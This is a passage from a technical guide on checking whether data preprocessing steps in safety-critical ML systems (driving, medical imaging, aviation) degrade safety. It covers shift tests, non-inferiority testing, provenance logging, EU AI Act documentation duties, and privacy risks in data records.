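Developers can instead train the autoencoder and classifier together, so that classification errors also influence what the compression keeps. This protects only the distinctions in the labels, and common cases still dominate training unless developers give rare hazards extra weight.

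### What fewer features make easier

Using fewer features can also make a system safer. If 50 patients each have 1,000 blood measurements, some measurements will separate the sick from the healthy by chance, and a model may rely on them. Removing features reduces this overfitting. *SubspaceAD* (2026) uses PCA to learn what normal images look like from only a few examples, where a more flexible method could overfit. Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023), in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, report that redundant features increase computation and make abnormal images harder to detect. They reduce the features by keeping the low-variance components.

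Having fewer features also makes coverage checks practical. Dividing 10 measurements into 5 intervals each gives nearly 10 million combinations to check, while 4 measurements give 625. Tools for proving that a model behaves safely for every input within a range also have fewer dimensions to search.

Both kinds of check apply only to the reduced data. They cannot distinguish two situations that differ only along a discarded direction, and an interval of a principal component may not correspond to a condition an engineer can recognise, such as heavy rain. Feature selection avoids the second problem.

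### Choosing k by the miss rate

SAS describes choosing k by the error in predicting records left out of the fitting. This is better than using variance because it takes account of the outcome, but rare hazards barely affect an error averaged over all records. A safety-critical team should instead choose k as follows:

1. Collect validation examples of each hazardous case in the safety requirements, and keep them separate from the final verification data.
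2. Train a model on all the measurements and record its miss rate for each hazard, at a false-alarm rate the system can tolerate.
3. Refit PCA and retrain the model for several values of k, keeping the false-alarm rate the same. Otherwise a model could appear safer simply because it raises more alarms.
4. Choose the smallest k for which every hazard's miss rate stays within its limit and close to that of the full model.
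5. If no value of k works, add back the component or measurement that contains the missing signal, or don't reduce the data.

To find the missing signal, the team can score each component by squaring the difference between the average hazardous record and the average ordinary one, then dividing by the component's variance among ordinary records. In the oil-pressure example, the score is 50/100 = 0.5 for the retained component and 50/0.01 = 5,000 for the discarded one.

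This comparison needs examples of the hazard. For unfamiliar faults, the team can also keep each record's squared reconstruction error, which *SubspaceAD* uses to detect anomalies. In the oil-pressure example, this error would rise from about 0.01 to about 50 during a fault.

The signal is harder to see when PCA discards many components, because their ordinary variation adds up. If it discards 1,000 independent, normally distributed components, each with a variance of 0.01, the squared reconstruction error averages 10 and typically varies by about 0.45. A shift of 0.5 in one component, five times that component's standard deviation, adds only about 0.25 to the error and could easily go unnoticed.

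## Testing whether a step has made the model less safe

Choosing the number of principal components by the miss rate for each hazard is one use of a test that works for any preprocessing step. The team first compares the data before and after the step, which takes little work and can quickly show that the step has removed the night scenes. It then trains models with and without the step and compares their mistakes. This takes much more work, but it measures safety directly.

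### Comparing the data before and after

The simplest comparison is to count the examples in each subgroup and each combination of operating conditions before and after the step. If a combination falls below the minimum in the data requirements, the step has failed and the team needs no further statistics. Counts only cover labelled groups, so the team also needs tests that can find changes that the labels don't capture.

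The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one measurement, such as image brightness, in two sets of data. Let A(x) and B(x) be the shares of each set with a value of x or less. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |A(x) − B(x)|.

D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if their values don't overlap. With n independent records in one set and m in the other, chance alone produces a D above about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)) only 5 percent of the time.

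Suppose the blur filter described at the start, which keeps 95 percent of day frames and 40 percent of night frames, processes 950 day frames and 50 night frames, and every night frame is darker than every day frame. Comparing all 1,000 original frames with the 922 kept frames gives a D of about 0.03, below the threshold of 0.06, so the test does not detect the loss of most night scenes. This comparison also violates the test's independence assumption, because all 922 kept frames appear in both sets. Comparing the kept frames with the 78 rejected frames works better. Night scenes make up 2 percent of the kept frames and 39 percent of the rejected frames, so D is about 0.37, well above the threshold of 0.16.

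If a step alters records instead of removing them, the team can match each record to its processed version and inspect the largest changes. This can catch serious errors that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses. For example, if a software fault attaches every blood test to the wrong patient, the column still contains the same values, so the test statistic D is exactly 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many measurements at once. It uses a similarity score k, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones:

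MMD² = average k within set A + average k within set B − 2 · average k between A and B.

If the sets have the same distribution, records are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to 0. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, software pools the records, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. For images, a pretrained network usually converts each picture into a shorter list of numbers first. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that MMD has detected shifts less accurately than either a domain classifier or a method that compares an existing model's outputs on the two sets.

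A domain classifier is a model trained to tell which set a record came from. If the sets are equal in size and the classifier is right only half the time on unseen records, it has found no difference. If it does better, the records it classifies most confidently often show what changed. The classifier is most useful for comparing kept and rejected records. It is less useful after resizing or compression, because image models can detect even harmless traces of this processing.

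### What EASA and MLEAP conclude about these tests

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) suggests checking data for completeness, under DM-07-1, by counting examples for each combination of conditions and by plotting the data on two or three principal components. Empty areas or dense clusters in the plot may indicate gaps. However, as the previous section showed, the plot can hide a gap that lies along a discarded component.

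DM-07-2 concerns representativeness, meaning that the data follow the intended distribution. EASA accepts the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and similar methods for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day and brightness, but warns that these may be "too shallow" for images, since nobody can list every possible background. For images it describes a distribution discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a data set belongs to the intended distribution. The team must show that this probability is high for data that belong and low for data that don't. EASA also advises setting requirements for the method before using it, so that nobody picks a test because it gives a convenient result.

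EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to test such methods on aviation tasks, including collision avoidance and finding damage on aircraft. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), lists more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and concludes that no method the project tested could isolate even some of them. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis, and no single tool was enough. A team can therefore use these tests to find problems, but passing them is weak evidence that the data are adequate.

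### Large harmless shifts and small dangerous ones

Converting every temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius can give a D of 1, the largest possible shift, but does no harm if the deployed system makes the same conversion. Deleting all 20 images of wheelchair users from a set of 100,000 gives a D of at most 0.0002, which is far too small to detect. The model may then fail to recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians.

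In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser and colleagues tested many ways of detecting shifts in image data. The best methods could often detect large shifts with only 20 examples, but smaller shifts required orders of magnitude more. In one case, the researchers detected a shift that did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so detecting a shift is not enough to show that a model has become less accurate.

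*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats these experiments. With 1,000 small photographs of everyday objects, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests never detected changes designed to fool a classifier, and MMD detected them in 7 percent of trials. When the researchers removed images of particular classes, a change more relevant to filtering, MMD detected it in 27 percent of trials and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests in at most 13 percent. A filter that removes a whole type of object could easily pass all of these tests.

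### Training models with and without the step

An ablation experiment measures what a step does to the model. The team trains some models with the step and others without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares their miss rates. Several details decide whether the comparison is fair:

- Both groups of models receive the same unaltered verification data, through the processing that each would have in deployment. A model trained on shrunken images shrinks each frame first, while a model trained on blurred faces receives sharp ones.
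- The team spends equal effort on adjusting the training settings for each group. Otherwise, it may be measuring which group had better settings.
- Both groups operate at the same false-alarm rate, as when choosing the number of principal components.
- If the step deletes records, a third group trains on data from which the team has deleted the same number at random. This shows whether the harm comes from losing those particular records or from having less data.

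According to *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), test data must be unused during development, representative of the intended use and correctly labelled. Preprocessing can violate each of these requirements, for example by leaving copies of one scan in both training and test data, filtering out difficult cases, or mistakenly changing correct labels. EASA says test data for safety-related systems should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at the limits of what an aircraft can do. Hodge and colleagues say independent testers should do the final verification.

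Training also involves chance. A random seed is a number that determines the model's initial values and the order in which it receives the examples, so two seeds can produce models that make different mistakes. Suppose five models trained without a step miss 5.0, 5.4, 4.7, 5.2 and 4.7 percent of pedestrians at night, and five trained with it miss 5.9, 5.3, 6.2, 5.6 and 6.0 percent. A team that trained only the second model in each group would conclude that the step helps slightly. The averages are 5.0 and 5.8 percent, an increase of 0.8 points, but given the spread between seeds, the true increase could plausibly be as high as 1.2 points. The limited number of test cases adds uncertainty.

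*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses five seeds and only describes the differences between them, because five are too few to give a hypothesis test meaningful power. Using more seeds gives a more reliable estimate of the step's general effect, but the team must also test the particular model it plans to release, since that is the one that will affect patients or road users.

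### Judging models by the safety requirement

The MLEAP Consortium asks what 95 percent accuracy means if nobody knows where the 5 percent of errors fall. A team should therefore compare miss rates separately for each subgroup and condition named in the safety requirements. It should also measure the failure that causes harm, which may not be an error on a single image.

Pai's system for aircraft, for example, collects 12 images of a No Entry sign and confirms the sign if the model has detected it in enough of them. The system may miss at most 1 sign in 5,000, a limit that allows for an average of two signs per flight. Suppose it needs 6 detections, and misses in different images are independent. If the model misses the sign in 10 percent of images, the system fails to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000. If a preprocessing step raises the model's miss rate to 15 percent, the system fails to confirm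 about 1 sign in 1,500, which is 13 times as many and over the limit. Real failure rates would be higher, because misses tend to cluster. The team should therefore run recordings of whole approaches through the complete system instead of calculating its failure rate from single images.

### Testing combinations of steps

A step that is harmless alone can do damage after another step. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 5 percent of people with neither of two steps, 5.5 percent with face blurring alone, 6 percent with image shrinking alone, and 9 percent with both. The interaction is the part of the damage that the separate effects don't explain:

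9 − 5.5 − 6 + 5 = 2.5 points.

Five steps can be combined in 32 ways, and training each combination with five seeds takes 160 runs. Training with all five steps, with none, and with each step left out in turn takes only 35 runs, but this can miss steps that do the same damage. If a blur filter and a contrast filter both delete the night frames, leaving out either one changes nothing because the other still deletes them. Also training with each step on its own reveals the damage and brings the total to 60 runs.

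For five steps, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each step and the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more steps are negligible. If the order of steps could matter, as it does for imputation and an outlier filter, the team should treat each plausible order as a separate option.

These experiments should use unaltered validation data, which leaves the verification data for the final comparison with the baseline.

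### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few test cases, the evidence is rarely strong, even when one model is much worse. Suppose one model misses 10 of 200 tumours and another misses 16 of 200 in a separate sample. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the second model's true miss rate could plausibly be almost 8 percentage points higher than the first's. A team that accepts a step whenever it finds no significant harm can therefore accept almost any step by testing on too few cases.

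Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated this mistake. Their new model was better than the old one in 31 subgroups but worse by 0.022 in the remaining one, just over the tolerance of 0.02. Each subgroup had 512 test cases. A rule that releases a model unless a test detects harm released this one in 99.7 percent of trials, compared with 2.6 percent for a non-inferiority rule. With only the harmed subgroup, the first rule released the model in 92.7 percent of trials. The rate was higher with 32 subgroups because the usual correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each one.

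### How a non-inferiority test works

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the step makes the model worse by at least a fixed margin, and the team must collect enough evidence to reject this. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, set the margin Δ, the largest increase in the miss rate that the safety requirement can tolerate.
2. Test models with and without the step on the same cases and calculate the increase in the miss rate.
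3. Calculate an upper limit for the true increase that would be too low in only 5 percent of repeated tests.
4. Accept the step only if this upper limit is below Δ.

For a safety-critical model, the safety analysis should set the margin, and the margin should then determine how many test cases to collect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) instead uses a margin of 2 points because that is about the smallest its 2,000 test items can support, and it recommends a smaller margin where errors have serious consequences. A one-point drop in pedestrian detection, from 95 to 94 percent, means 20 percent more missed pedestrians.

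The number of cases needed for each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / Δ²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a step that reaches the margin to 5 percent. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives a harmless step an 80 percent chance of passing. If both models really detect 95 percent of cases and the margin is 1 point, then

n = 2.487² · (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.01² ≈ 5,900.

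All 5,900 must be real tumours or pedestrians, because images that contain neither give no information about the miss rate. At the stricter 2.5 percent level used in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the number rises to about 7,500.

Testing both models on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases needed, because cases that both models detect or both miss don't affect the difference. If the models' results differ on only 2 percent of cases, the team needs 2.487² · 0.02 / 0.01², or about 1,240 cases. The team can estimate this percentage from a pilot test.

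The model must also meet its safety requirement in absolute terms. If the baseline already misses too many pedestrians, a model that is no worse is still unsafe. Five steps that each lower performance by just under 1 point can together lower it by almost 5, so the final test should compare the whole pipeline with the original baseline.

### Rare subgroups and repeated frames

Finding no misses is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's true miss rate is 1 percent, the chance that it detects 300 cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Zero misses in 300 cases is therefore consistent with a miss rate of about 1 percent, and zero misses in 40 cases with a rate of about 7 percent.

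The step must pass in every subgroup. Zhang, Wu and Qian explain that this rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because a harmful step can get through only if the test wrongly passes it in the subgroup it harms. But a harmless step may also fail. If each of ten subgroups has an independent 80 percent chance of passing, all ten pass only 11 percent of the time. Raising the overall chance to 80 percent takes about 12,700 cases per subgroup instead of 5,900, if each model is tested on separate cases. Zhang, Wu and Qian had too few test cases to certify any new model in their experiments on images of digits, so the procedure kept the old one every time.

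Many teams appear to have enough cases because they count frames, but frames of the same person aren't independent. With m frames per person and a correlation of ρ between their results, N frames are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. If 6,000 frames show 200 pedestrians for 30 frames each, and the correlation is 0.5, the frames are worth about 390 cases. The same applies to several scans of one patient.

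*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a non-inferiority test for clustered data. The test adds up the results for each patient or other cluster before estimating the uncertainty, so it doesn't need to assume how strongly results within a cluster are related. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored the clusters underestimated the uncertainty. The method can also use a pilot sample to plan the size of the full test. It needs many independent clusters, so it wouldn't be reliable for a test based on three long drives.

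### When the original data are gone

Developers who receive only blurred images or de-identified records can't train a model without the step. The best alternative is usually to send the test to whoever still holds the originals. In a secure enclave, a locked-down computer system, developers can run code on the originals but take out only results that the data holder has checked. If the enclave is powerful enough, they can train both groups of models there, with and without the step. Otherwise, they can at least test the finished model on unaltered data, which shows whether the model meets its safety requirement but not how much harm the step did.

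The team should ask for the number of cases and misses in each subgroup, and the number of cases on which the models disagree. Hospitals often withhold counts below a limit such as 10 to protect patients, which could hide the rare groups that matter most. The hospital can instead run the non-inferiority test itself and report only whether each group passed.

If nobody has kept the originals, the team can collect a new sample from people who consent to the use of their unaltered data. A few hundred carefully chosen cases can reveal a large failure, although they can't rule out a 1-point loss. Volunteers may differ from other patients, so the team should recruit people from the subgroups most at risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current EU definition of informed consent for real-world tests, which must be voluntary, specific to the test and based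 on all the relevant information.

Simulating the step's effect is the weakest option. A team can apply the same step to a similar public data set that still has its originals and measure the effect there. It can also apply the step more strongly to its own data, for example by blurring images further. If the extra blur sharply raises the miss rate for close pedestrians, the existing blur has probably done some harm too. If it doesn't, the existing blur may still have done harm by already removing all the useful detail.

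### Using sensitive data to check subgroups

Sometimes the original data exist, but the team lacks the attributes that define a subgroup, such as ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, health and religion, among others, as special categories and normally forbids their use without a specific legal basis. Age and sex are personal data but not special categories.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems such a basis for detecting and correcting bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph in July 2026 and moved its content to a new Article 4a. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

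- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
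- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a also covers organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems, but it doesn't require them to run such checks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force, while the deadlines for many high-risk duties have moved to 2027 and 2028. The regulation's preamble says providers should be able to use the new basis to prepare for those duties.

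Two of the conditions affect how a team designs its test. The ban on sharing makes it hard to send sensitive data to an outside tester, which favours testing where the data already are. The deletion rule may prevent repeat tests on the same people after an update, so the team should keep the anonymous totals and plan how to collect a new sample. Only a few articles of the amended Act apply to high-risk systems in products such as cars, which have their own safety legislation. Article 4a isn't one of them, so carmakers need another legal basis.

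### Accepting, changing or rejecting a step

The team should write down its rule before the final test:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every subgroup meets its safety limit, and the upper limit of the increase in misses is below the margin in each | Accept the step |
| A subgroup fails, but a milder setting or an exception for certain records might fix it | Change the step and test the new version on new cases |
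| The range of plausible increases includes the margin | Keep the previous pipeline, or collect more cases under a plan fixed in advance |
| Even the lower limit of the increase is above the margin, and no planned change has helped | Reject the step |
| The law requires the step, but every version fails | Train on the originals in a secure system, or exclude the affected conditions from the system's intended use |

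Excluding conditions from a model's use only works if the system can recognise and avoid them. A hospital can send children's scans to a radiologist, but a car can't rule out encountering pedestrians at close range.

A team needs new cases after a change because a model tested repeatedly on the same data will eventually pass by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 models that were all slightly too harmful to release. Testing each at the 5 percent level on the same data led to a harmful release in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent by the number of models reduced this to 3.0 percent. A team trying five versions of a filter on one set of data can therefore test each at the 1 percent level, which raises the number of cases needed for each model from 5,900 to about 9,500.

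### Checks after deployment

A step can become unsafe after the team has accepted it. A new camera may produce sharper faces than the verification data contained, or a clinic may start to see older patients. The team should regularly repeat the data comparisons between live inputs and the verification data, and count how many inputs each filter rejects in each condition.

Misses are harder to monitor because nobody receives an alarm. If 1 patient in 100 has a tumour and the model misses 5 percent of tumours, only about 1 negative result in 2,000 is wrong. A review of 1,000 random negative results would have a 60 percent chance of finding no misses. A hospital can learn more by checking which patients with negative results were later diagnosed with cancer.

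Real diagnoses take time to arrive. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a way to get an earlier warning. It estimates how likely each prediction is to be correct, then uses a non-inferiority test to compare the estimates for the live data with those for the original test data. This needs no labels for the live data, but the estimates may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so a good result can't replace later checks against real diagnoses.

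When the data change, the team has to find out why. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a map of how each quantity depends on others. The team uses the map to find which part of the system a change came from, then which component, and finally whether a real change in the world explains it. If average lactate readings double overnight, for example, the team would check for a change of units in the software before concluding that the patients are sicker. Leest and colleagues have not yet evaluated the method.

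Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each alert, including what to do immediately and how to assess its effect. For a preprocessing step, the immediate response may be to return to the previous model and pipeline, so the team needs to keep both in working order.

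## Recording what was done to the data

A team returning to an earlier pipeline needs to know exactly what that pipeline did to the data, as does a regulator judging the system, an engineer investigating an accident, or another hospital thinking of reusing the data. The record should let them repeat each step, see what it removed or altered, and trace a model failure back to the step that caused it.

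### Repeating steps and tracing failures

To repeat a step, an outsider needs the same input, code and settings. The team can also save a hash of each file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. An outsider who reruns the step and gets the same hashes has repeated it exactly. Some steps can't be repeated exactly. A generator of synthetic faces makes random choices, and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. For these steps the team should record the random seed, keep the output, and state how large a difference between runs is acceptable.

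Recording how many examples remain after each preprocessing step makes failures much easier to trace. Suppose a car's detector misses cyclists at night, and the record shows that 1,200 labelled night cyclists were collected, with 1,150 left after removing duplicates, 460 after a blur filter and 450 after balancing the classes. The blur filter removed 690 of them, so an investigator would suspect it first and could check by training a model without it. Without the counts, the investigator would have to test every step.

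Checks on the deployed system are a poor substitute for recording what was done to the data. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of systems such as autonomous vehicles and industrial sensors. It suggests that mistakes in handling data can become embedded in the training data and then be difficult to detect while the system runs. Monitors often check live data by comparing them with the training data, which doesn't reveal errors in the training data themselves. Only 9 of the 27 studies dealt with traceability, and none covered the data's whole lifecycle from requirements to deployment.

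In one simulation in the review, the share of faults that a model detected fell from 91.1 to 78.3 percent over successive rounds of training as a sensor in a hydraulic system drifted. Removing the influence of chosen data from the trained model recovered much of the loss. Good records make this technique possible because a team has to know which data came from the faulty sensor.

### What to write down for each step

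Each step needs its own entry, with its purpose, its place in the order, the exact version of the code, and the settings. Fitted constants, such as the mean used in normalisation, need a separate field that identifies the data they were computed from, so that an outsider can check that no test patients contributed to them.

The entry should state how many examples there were before and after the step for every subgroup in the safety requirements. These counts will be equal if the step alters examples without deleting any, so the entry should also state how many examples the step altered. The remaining fields link the step to the test results, the people who approved it and the requirements it could affect.

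Here is a complete entry for blurring faces in a driving data set. The project and all its numbers are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Face blurring, version 2 |
| Purpose | Hide the identities of people in street video before it leaves the secure system |
| Order | Step 4 of 6, after labelling and before resizing |
| Where it runs | Training data only; the car's detector receives unblurred frames |
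| Data | Data set D3 in, D4 out, with a hash for every file |
| Code | Commit 7c41e9a, face detector 2.1, and a saved copy of every software library |
| Settings | Detection threshold 0.30; blur with a standard deviation of a quarter of the face's width, reaching a tenth of a width beyond the face; no blur on faces under 8 pixels wide |
| Fitted constants | The detection threshold, chosen on 500 hand-marked frames that are in no other data set |
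| Frames | 100,000 in, 100,000 out |
| Pedestrians within 10 metres, day | 6,000 in, 6,000 out, 3,900 with a blurred face |
| Pedestrians within 10 metres, night | 800 in, 800 out, 280 with a blurred face |
| Pedestrians farther away | 173,200 in, 173,200 out, 24,660 with a blurred face |
| Stop signs | 9,000 in, 9,000 out; the code restored the original pixels in 9 that a false blur overlapped |
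| Detail lost | Facial features and gaze; unsuitable for a model that predicts whether a pedestrian has seen the car |
| Requirements affected | The detector misses at most 5 percent of pedestrians within 10 metres by day and 7 percent at night; no blur overlaps a labelled sign |
| Privacy check | In 500 new frames, the software blurred 528 of 540 visible faces by day and 54 of 60 at night |
| Safety test, day | On unblurred frames of 3,000 pedestrians, misses rose from 120 to 129; upper limit of the increase 0.7 points, margin 1 point |
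| Safety test, night | On unblurred frames of 3,000 pedestrians, misses rose from 180 to 183; upper limit of the increase 0.5 points, margin 1 point |
| Earlier versions | Version 1 blurred half a width beyond each face; rejected because the upper limit at night was 2.1 points |
| Decision | Accepted on 3 November 2026 by the safety lead and the privacy officer |
| Retest if | The camera, the face detector, a setting or an earlier step changes |

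An outsider can use this entry to question the team's decision. The software blurred 97 percent of visible faces overall but 90 percent at night, and the night figure comes from only 60 faces. The night safety test is also less reassuring than it looks, because only 35 percent of the close pedestrians in the night training data had a blurred face, compared with 65 percent by day, so the model still learned mostly from unblurred people. The result might change if a better face detector raised that share.

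The entry for version 1 is also worth keeping. A later engineer can learn from it that widening the blur has already failed, and an assessor can see how many versions the team tried before one passed.

### What existing schemes ask for

Developers who follow AMLAS, a method by Paterson and colleagues, keep a data generation log. They record how they collected, preprocessed and augmented the data, why they chose each approach, any analysis they did, the problems that arose, and any decisions to gather particular samples. In the safety case, the log provides context for the claim that the data meet their requirements. The evidence for that claim comes from separate validation results on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, so even an excellent log isn't enough to show that the data are adequate.

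EASA's *Concept Paper* is stricter about reproducibility. Under item DM-07-4, applicants should be able to trace each data set unambiguously back to its source, including the intermediate versions, and "each operation should be shown to be reproducible". EASA considers this particularly important when a team cleans data or turns them into features. Under DM-07-3, applicants should also look for mistakes that people or tools make during cleaning, so the log should record any correction that later turned out to be wrong.

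De-identification can prevent a developer from meeting DM-07-4 alone. One of the cancer-imaging projects that Kondylakis and colleagues compared keeps no table linking new patient identifiers to old ones. A developer can trace such data only back to the version the hospital released. The hospital needs its own log of what it did to the data before release, including a hash of the released version to link its log to the developer's.

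Three other schemes are mainly for people who receive a data set or read about it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a data set's creators. It asks what preprocessing, cleaning and labelling they did, whether they kept the raw data, and whether the software they used is available. It also asks whether any of this could affect future uses. In their answer, the creators of a blurred data set should warn against using it to predict gaze.

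SPDX is a standard format for listing the components of software, and version 3.0 extended it to data sets. Its fields for preprocessing and anonymisation methods are optional free text, so "faces blurred" would be a valid entry. But software can search SPDX records, so if someone discovers a fault in a public data set, a manufacturer can quickly find every product that used it.

For research papers, the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Mongan, Moy and Kahn, 2020) asks researchers to describe preprocessing in enough detail that others could reproduce it, including normalisation, resampling and window settings. It also covers de-identification, missing data, and how many cases the researchers excluded. The checklist is more specific than the other schemes, but a paper rarely has room for every setting.

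None of these schemes explicitly includes counts by subgroup before and after every step. A team can keep those counts in the internal log and write the datasheet, the SPDX entry and the paper from it. Writing each document separately takes more work and makes contradictions between them more likely.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage how they prepare data. Article 10(2)(c), in the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, gives annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation as examples. Removing names from records is also a way of preparing data, although the list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't mention de-identification. Article 10(2) also covers the origin of the data, assumptions about what they measure, and gaps that would prevent compliance.

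Providers will also have to keep technical documentation. In its original 2024 wording, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires datasheets that describe where the data came from, how the provider selected and labelled them, and how it cleaned them, for example by detecting outliers. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and a description of relevant changes during the system's life. A provider could arguably satisfy the cleaning requirement with a short paragraph that omits counts and the order of steps, which is much less detail than the entry above gives.

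These duties don't apply yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments the European Union signed on 8 July 2026 delay Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 10 and the documentation duty. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients.
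- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

The Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the July amendments moved machinery to the same part of Annex I and changed the civil aviation regulation. Makers of these products should look to those laws for binding documentation duties.

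A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard for data sets is unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, with the others still in development.

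The draft standard on data sets is prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it covers creating, preparing and managing data sets, and includes ways to measure their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version had separate chapters on raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use, and the maintenance chapter also covered retiring a data set. A team can use this outline to organise its records, but following a draft gives no legal presumption of compliance.

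The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, processed and labelled their data when they apply to sell a device. The FDA's plan for fiscal year 2026 put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list". FDA guidance isn't binding even when final, but it indicates what reviewers will ask for. A manufacturer should check for a final version before applying.

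### How much developers disclose

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked what developers had published about how they pretrained 41 publicly downloadable language models from 17 families. They used 24 yes-or-no criteria, 3 of them about data processing. For 14 of the models, developers had also released the training code and substantial information about the data. The other 27 were "open-weight", meaning developers had released the finished model but little of what went into it.

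| Processing criterion | Open-weight models that met it | Models with code and data information that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | 14 of 27 | 14 of 14 |
| Methods | 10 of 27 | 14 of 14 |
| Techniques | 6 of 27 | 14 of 14 |

A hospital that builds a clinical assistant on an open-weight model will therefore often be unable to find out how the developer filtered the training text. None of the 41 models met the criterion on overlap between training and test data, so a high score on a medical exam could partly reflect questions that were in the model's training data.

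Newer models were not consistently better documented. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases in the same family, the total score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Later releases lost credit for a processing criterion 13 times and gained it 9 times. Meta's first Llama models met all three processing criteria, Llama 2 met none, and Llama 3.1 met all three again. Even when the total stayed the same, the criteria met could change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained credit for three criteria and lost it for three others.

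Islam and Zaman gave a new model credit for an earlier report only if its developer stated that the earlier details still applied, so a developer could lose a criterion without withdrawing information or stopping filtering. The rule is reasonable because a reader can't otherwise know whether an old description of a filter fits the new model. A language model first assessed each document, and both researchers then checked every score. Some errors may remain because the researchers didn't score the documents independently. The study also left out models that companies offer only through their own services, so it provides no evidence about those.

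Medical papers and data sets have similar gaps. A sentence or two in the stomach-cancer study by Zhang, Li and colleagues would have settled whether test patients contributed to the normalisation constants. A similar note accompanying the public MRI images that Shimron and colleagues investigated could have warned researchers that the images had been processed.

### When the record reveals personal data

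A detailed record can undo some of the protection it describes. Suppose a log gives the average weight of 20 patients as 80 kilograms before an outlier filter, and 77 kilograms for the 19 who remain. Anyone can calculate that the removed patient weighed

20 × 80 − 19 × 77 = 137 kilograms.

Several other fields carry similar risks:

- The constants for min-max normalisation include the largest value in the data, which might be the exact age of a hospital's oldest patient.
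- The random seed for shifting dates, together with the code, lets a reader reverse every shift.
- A hash of a patient number is easy to reverse if the number has only nine free digits. A computer can hash all billion possibilities and look for a match.
- Error messages often contain file names, which may include a patient's name.
- If a hospital withholds a count below 10 but publishes a total of 412 and a count of 405 for everyone else, subtraction gives the missing 7.

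The usual solution is to keep two versions of the record. The full version stays in the secure system with the original data, where authorised assessors can read it. The version for outsiders leaves out seeds, keys and error messages, gives percentiles instead of extreme values, and rounds counts. The hospital can hash patient numbers with a secret key that it doesn't share.

Rounding, like withholding small counts, can hide losses in rare groups. If the hospital rounds to the nearest 10, a subgroup that shrinks from 14 patients to 6 appears as 10 both times. The outside version should therefore also state whether each subgroup's exact count still meets its required minimum.

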